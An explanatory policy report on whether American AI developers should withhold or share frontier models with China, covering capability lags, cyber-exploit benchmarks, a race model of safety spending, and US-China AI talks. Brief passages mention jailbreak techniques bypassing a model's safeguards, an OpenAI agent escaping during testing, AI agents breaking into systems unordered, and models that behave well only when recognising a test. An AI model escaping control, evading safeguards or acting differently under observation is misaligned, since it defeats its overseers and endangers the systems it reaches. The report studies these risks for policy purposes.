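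Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they could complete. It found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is doubtful because a single strong release from a closed developer could change the rate for closed models.

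### What a few months are worth

When models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four months behind the best can handle tasks about 55 per cent as long as the best model can, and one eight months behind about 31 per cent.

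The value of keeping a rival behind depends on whether the aim is to slow its research, deny it a dangerous ability, or give defenders time to prepare. People often argue for refusal without saying which aim they have, though the same delay can help greatly with one and hardly at all with another.

**Slowing a rival's research.** A Chinese company without access to Claude can still use Chinese models, so it loses only the advantage Claude has over them. Suppose its researchers work 1.5 times as fast with the best American model as they would without AI, and 1.4 times as fast with a Chinese one. Work that would take 12 months with the American model would take nearly 13 with the Chinese one. If AI did much more of the research, and the models made researchers 4 times and 3 times as fast, the same work would take 16 months with the Chinese model. These speeds are made up, but they show that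 refusal slows research more as researchers come to rely more on AI.

A rival that stays a few months behind still reaches each level of ability. The delay would matter much more if the leader could use its best model to build the next one faster than the rival could respond. A shortage of computing power probably slows Chinese companies more than a lack of American models does. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

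Denying a rival a dangerous ability works only until the rival can get it elsewhere. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made restrictions on Mythos pointless. He was slightly early, since Kimi K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench in July, but GLM-5.3 soon made his argument much stronger.

GLM-5.3 also has weaker safeguards than American models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. So by September, a hacker whom Anthropic refused could download a model about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits and much easier to misuse.

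American companies had released stronger models by then. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, Mythos Preview scored 165, and the two leading American models of October both scored 171. Refusing access could still keep a rival from getting those newer models' abilities, but probably for only a few months each time.

Average scores can also overstate how much protection a rival's lag provides. Kimi K3 completed the institutes' simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with two attempts using a model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The extra attempts cost money and might alert a real defender, but they would not stop a patient intelligence agency from attacking a poorly guarded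 target.

A delay of a few months can be very useful to defenders who have a strong model before attackers do. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable model was freely available.

The benefit depends on how quickly people fix the flaws and install the updates. Browser makers now release updates every week, so they can deliver about 21 rounds of fixes in five months. A factory that updates its control system once a year may not install any in that time. By Anthropic's count, only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported in open-source software by early November were known to be fixed.

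A published security fix can even help attackers until users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

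The researchers had first spent over $100,000 setting up and developing the method, and the attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Similar attacks on Chrome failed. Even so, the experiment shows that finding flaws early is not enough. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install and delivering them sooner after publication.

A ban on Chinese customers is not enough to give defenders time. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from almost everyone, including American criminals. If it had sold the model to the public and refused only Chinese-owned companies, hackers in other countries could have used it from the first day.

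### Whether refusal works in practice

Zhipu nearly matched Mythos Preview, apparently without distilling it. This is probably the best test so far of whether a rival needs access to a model to catch up with it. But Zhipu could use other American models, so the case doesn't show how well it would have done without any American models.

The effect of withholding ordinary models is harder to measure. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned customers in September 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose by about a month over the following winter and spring. This is weak evidence about what a complete refusal would do, because a change that small could have many causes and Chinese companies never lost access to American models entirely.

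Kimi K3's results don't settle the question either. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's general index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. This suggests that copying the latest American models gave it no sudden gain, but earlier distillation may have contributed to the trend.

Companies can enforce a short list of approved users more easily than a ban on one country's firms. Anthropic could check each Mythos Preview partner individually, but to enforce a general ban it has to find hidden Chinese owners among all its customers. Even with the short list, an unapproved group gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier on the first day.

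Imperfect enforcement is more useful against large-scale copying than against espionage. A company needs a great many exchanges with a model to distil it, so closing the company's accounts can raise its costs and reduce what it collects. A spy agency may need only one account for long enough to break into a network.

### What refusal costs

The direct loss of revenue has been bearable. Anthropic's 2025 ban cost it perhaps 5 per cent of its annual sales. A larger commercial risk is that customers outside China will decide American models are unreliable and switch to Chinese ones.

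Some customers have already switched. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, models from the top American and Chinese developers were used about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese ones tripled, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. This raised the Chinese share of their combined use from about half to about 64 per cent. The article attributes some of the wider shift to the American government's unpredictable policy on access.

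Price is probably a bigger cause. According to the same article, an average test task cost $2.75 with Claude Fable, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, since many large businesses buy directly from the developer or through a cloud company. American developers can lose a share of OpenRouter's usage without losing as much revenue, because closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue there from May to September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

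Fear of losing access affects some buyers. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, explains that the security company Hacktron began testing open-weight models partly because the US government might restrict access to American models. Hacktron was at least as worried about hidden restrictions, where a model stops helping with security work and the customer can't tell why.

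Allied governments have had a similar worry since the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries cannot respond by training their own frontier models. The cost of training one grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, which would multiply it by 8 to 43 in three years. The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models.

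Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that these countries instead negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own machines, share resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, a broad American refusal could make allies more dependent on China. Most of this risk came from an order that covered every foreigner. A ban limited to Chinese-owned companies would give a German hospital or a Japanese bank much less reason to seek alternatives to American models, although either might still fear that a later ban would include it.

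Refusal can also encourage China to become more self-reliant, as fear of losing GPS encouraged others to build substitutes. The evidence for this is better for chips than for models. Chinese developers have learned to build models that run efficiently, partly because American export controls left them short of chips. Refusing them access to models probably adds less pressure, since companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot were already building their own while using Claude. For the same reason, selling them access probably wouldn't persuade them to stop building their own.

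China could retaliate by withholding its own models, and its October draft of export controls would give it a legal means to do so. American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models would then have to find replacements. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind the leading closed models, compared with three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Switching to Ergo would set these companies back about three months at first, and perhaps more as newer Chinese models came out. They could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded, because China cannot take those back.

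## Could limited sharing make both sides safer?

In April 2026 a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic to give China access to the Mythos model, and Anthropic refused. A company can still report flaws to a rival country's software makers, or compare testing methods with its researchers, without letting anyone there use the model. These steps could probably make both countries somewhat safer. The argument for letting a rival use the model is much weaker, because attackers as well as defenders could use it to find flaws.

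### China's request for Mythos

The request came up at a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, calls the meeting a Track 2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks that often prepare the way for official ones. The White House National Security Council was alarmed when it heard about the request, and US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

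China had a defensive reason to ask. Chinese banks, power companies and ministries run operating systems that Mythos could break into, but unlike Anthropic's partners, they could not use the model to find the flaws first.

By August, Chinese officials feared that the United States would use models like Mythos as offensive weapons, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. They also questioned why Anthropic denied China access for "normal purposes". Beijing was preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington punished Chinese ones, but it planned no immediate action.

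American officials had good reason to suspect the request. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Claude for espionage in 2025. If a Chinese institute had used Mythos to find software flaws, Anthropic could not have known whether the institute would report them to the software's makers or to an intelligence agency. The defensive motive may still have been genuine, since a government that fears an attack would want the model for its defenders as well as its hackers.

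China would also have found the access awkward to use. A Chinese bank that wanted Mythos to check its software would have had to send its code to an American company. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China already worries about American AI companies passing customers' data to the US government or military.

### Why share with a rival?

The simplest argument for sharing is that both countries depend on the same software. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. It disrupted hospitals in Britain and universities and petrol stations in China. If a Chinese defender had found the underlying flaw first and reported it, everyone would have gained.

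But a defender who finds a flaw can also keep it secret. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required software makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, often before a fix exists. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own hackers to use. With Mythos, China could quietly repair its own systems and use the same flaws against foreign ones.

Fear of falling behind can also make a rival more dangerous. Within months of the Mythos announcement, DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion, having previously relied entirely on its chief executive's money. Three people familiar with his thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa of The Information that Mythos had prompted the change. A government with the same fear might spend more on its own models, or sabotage its rival's. Niels Bohr had a similar worry when he urged the Allies to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb.

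An experiment gives this argument some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants raced each other for at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback if that player won or tied.

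Players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. Seeing an opponent take risks had a clearer effect, raising the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by roughly 80 to 90 per cent, other things being equal. These results came from exploratory analysis after both the study's planned hypotheses had failed. Setbacks in the game also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster might hit everyone.

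Limited sharing might do little to ease China's fears. China could not base its security on access that Anthropic or Washington could cut off at any time, so it would have as much reason as before to build its own models. It would also know that American hackers still had the strongest version.

Others argue for sharing because it is dangerous for one company or country to hold all the power that advanced AI may bring. Hosted access would do little to spread that power, since the maker stays in control. The maker would have to hand over weights or training know-how, which are the riskiest things to share. The recipient might also misuse its power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that advanced Chinese AI could deepen repression in China or threaten American military superiority. Courts, independent auditors and allied governments could limit an American company's power without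 strengthening a rival state.

A safer American model might also win users from Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Many ordinary businesses would probably use Claude if they could, but attackers would choose whichever model refused least, as defenders sometimes do. The Standard reported that in July 2026 the American company Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by an OpenAI agent that had escaped during testing, because the safeguards on closed American models were too strict for the job. Access to a safer model would also give Chinese companies more answers to distil, and distillation does not copy the original model's safeguards.

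### A model of an AI race

Sharing with a rival also affects how much each side spends on safety. The best-known mathematical treatment is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the model makes these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a fixed maximum.
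- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows it down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader will choose the highest level of safety that still gives the follower no reason to overtake. At that level the two payoffs are equal:

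s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ / e

(If Δ is larger than e, the leader can afford full safety.)

A leader can therefore put more into safety when its lead is bigger, but less when enmity is higher. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Giving the follower a better model might cut the lead to 0.1, which would raise the chance to 90 per cent. Sharing might also reduce enmity, but enmity would have to fall by half to bring the risk back to 80 per cent.

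Sharing the profits from AI could reduce enmity without narrowing the lead. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, so its rivals have less to lose if it wins.

The most surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other. The table gives the chance of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

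| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Two | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Three | 1 | 67 per cent | 75 per cent |

Teams that know they are nearly tied give up almost all their precautions, because a small cut in safety decides who wins. If they don't know how they compare, the same cut improves their chances of winning only slightly.

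The model describes 2026 poorly in some ways. Several companies have AI systems of similar strength, and no single release has ended the race. The teams in the model cannot negotiate or inspect one another, and safety always slows them down. Its finding about information applies only to what teams know about one another's capabilities. The experiment suggests that learning a rival is taking precautions could make a team more willing to take its own.

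Bostrom distinguished between these kinds of information in a 2017 article, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness about safety measures and goals would probably be good. Openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the race closer, leaving the leader no time for any precaution that caused a delay, but it would also make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI.

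*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research. Bostrom's distinction suggests sharing the research that makes models safer while withholding whatever would help a rival catch up.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the United States shared a safety device with the Soviet Union called the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, where a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers might otherwise have used the weapons.

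In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its nuclear weapon locks, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

The lock made an unauthorised explosion less likely without making the bomb more powerful. Few AI safety techniques are as separate from the capabilities of the system they protect. One standard method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, teaches it to refuse harmful requests but also makes it more helpful and easier to sell. Even a lock could have a military benefit, since a government that trusts its locks may be willing to keep more weapons ready to fire.

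Recipients may also distrust a rival's safety equipment. After 2001 the United States considered giving Pakistan similar locks but did not, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials also feared that the devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. A Chinese company would have the same worry about American safety software, but would worry less about a published method that its own engineers could program.

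Bucknall and colleagues looked for AI safety topics on which rivals could cooperate. They considered four risks: joint work could advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to plant a back door. They judged two areas easier than the others:

- Verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The check need not reveal anything else about the model.
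- Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights. These mostly write down what both sides already know.

Joint work by rivals on verification has a Cold War precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two countries agree on how to enforce limits on testing. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also learn about its security, and a rival could hide a flaw in a jointly built checking tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

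The researchers judged shared infrastructure and model testing harder to cooperate on. Either side could use shared computers to train dangerous models, and tests of a model's biological or nuclear weapons skills draw on secret knowledge. The study compared risks and did not measure benefits, so the easiest topics may not be the ones that would prevent the most harm.

### Options short of handing over a model

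Anthropic would give up the least if it helped Chinese defenders by sending vulnerability reports to the people who maintain the software. It already does this for open-source projects, whose repairs reach Chinese users too, and could do the same for software that Chinese companies make. Each report reveals one flaw and some evidence of what the model can do. The US government would also lose the chance to use that flaw in its own hacking.

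The main danger arises between reporting a software flaw and repairing it. Under China's reporting rules, a report to a Chinese software maker would soon reach the government. This hardly matters to anyone outside China if the product is used only there. But if the flaw is in a component that American hospitals also use, Anthropic should arrange a repair with the component's maintainers before telling the Chinese company.

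Exchanging test methods would help each country recognise a dangerous model before releasing it. American companies have already tested each other's models, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes results for Mythos Preview, so a general exchange with China would reveal little new. The two sides could describe how they run a test but keep the questions private so that developers cannot train for them. Detailed results need more care because they show where a model is strong and, under the race model, how close the race is.

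Some safety techniques would be fairly safe to share, such as ways to detect that a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test. A rival would gain little military power from these techniques, and everyone benefits if its models are less likely to escape human control. Sharing standards for protecting model weights would also make Chinese models harder for criminals to steal. American intelligence agencies might object, because the same protection would keep them out.

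Giving named defenders monitored access to a hosted model comes closest to what the think tank requested. Anthropic could give a Chinese power company an account for checking the company's software, log every request, and have the model refuse to write exploits. It could also cap the account's usage at a level too low for useful distillation. At 400 exchanges a day, the company would need more than a year to collect the 150,000 that Nathan Lambert judged too few to matter.

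A limit on exchanges would do much less to prevent spying, because an agency may need only one useful flaw. Anthropic could restrict the account to code that the power company wrote itself, but the account would then miss many of the flaws most likely to harm the company, which also depends on Windows, Linux and other software that is also used in other countries. If the account could check that software, someone could use it to find flaws in American computers.

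An independent laboratory in a third country could avoid part of this problem. Chinese companies would submit code, and the laboratory's staff would run the model on it and return only suggested repairs. The companies would still have to show their code to foreigners, and the laboratory would be an attractive target for spies from both countries. No government has announced such an arrangement.

Makers can also delay a model's wide release until others have repaired the software flaws the model found. This avoids giving rivals early access, but it protects Chinese systems only if someone has looked for flaws in Chinese software and reported them. The delay could be long, because few of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported are known to have been fixed.

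Some people in China favour controlled releases too. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in August that access to future models should depend on their power and risks, The Business Times reported. At a Chinese AI forum in July, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended sharing models that tests show to be "not too dangerous" and withholding the rest. The two countries would still have to agree on a threshold, and a Chinese company might see any limit set just above its own best model as an attempt to hold it back.

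### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have discussed tests, warnings and military rules, but they have announced no plan to share models. In July 2026, before the talks began, analysts told Reuters that American threats to sanction Chinese AI companies could prevent the dialogue planned for September.

The US-China talks on AI went ahead in New York, a few days before President Trump was due to host Xi Jinping on 24 September. Economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The state-run China Daily called the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described this as the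 countries' first AI dialogue, although Bucknall and colleagues mention an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024.

At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trump ruled out going much further, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, compared with the three to eight months researchers had estimated.

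The incident channel could be valuable because AI agents have already broken into systems without anyone ordering an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that an attack was not deliberate if American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure. A call would reveal some embarrassing details about a company's failure, but it might prevent retaliation.

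Much depends on details the governments had not published. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Promptly sharing technical evidence, such as the agents' logs, would make an honest explanation easier to believe.

In early November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the next round to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, even though Washington had tightened its rules on rented chips days earlier. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep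 AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) The agreement would go further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But an unwritten promise is easy to deny, and neither government has explained how the other could check compliance.

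On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.
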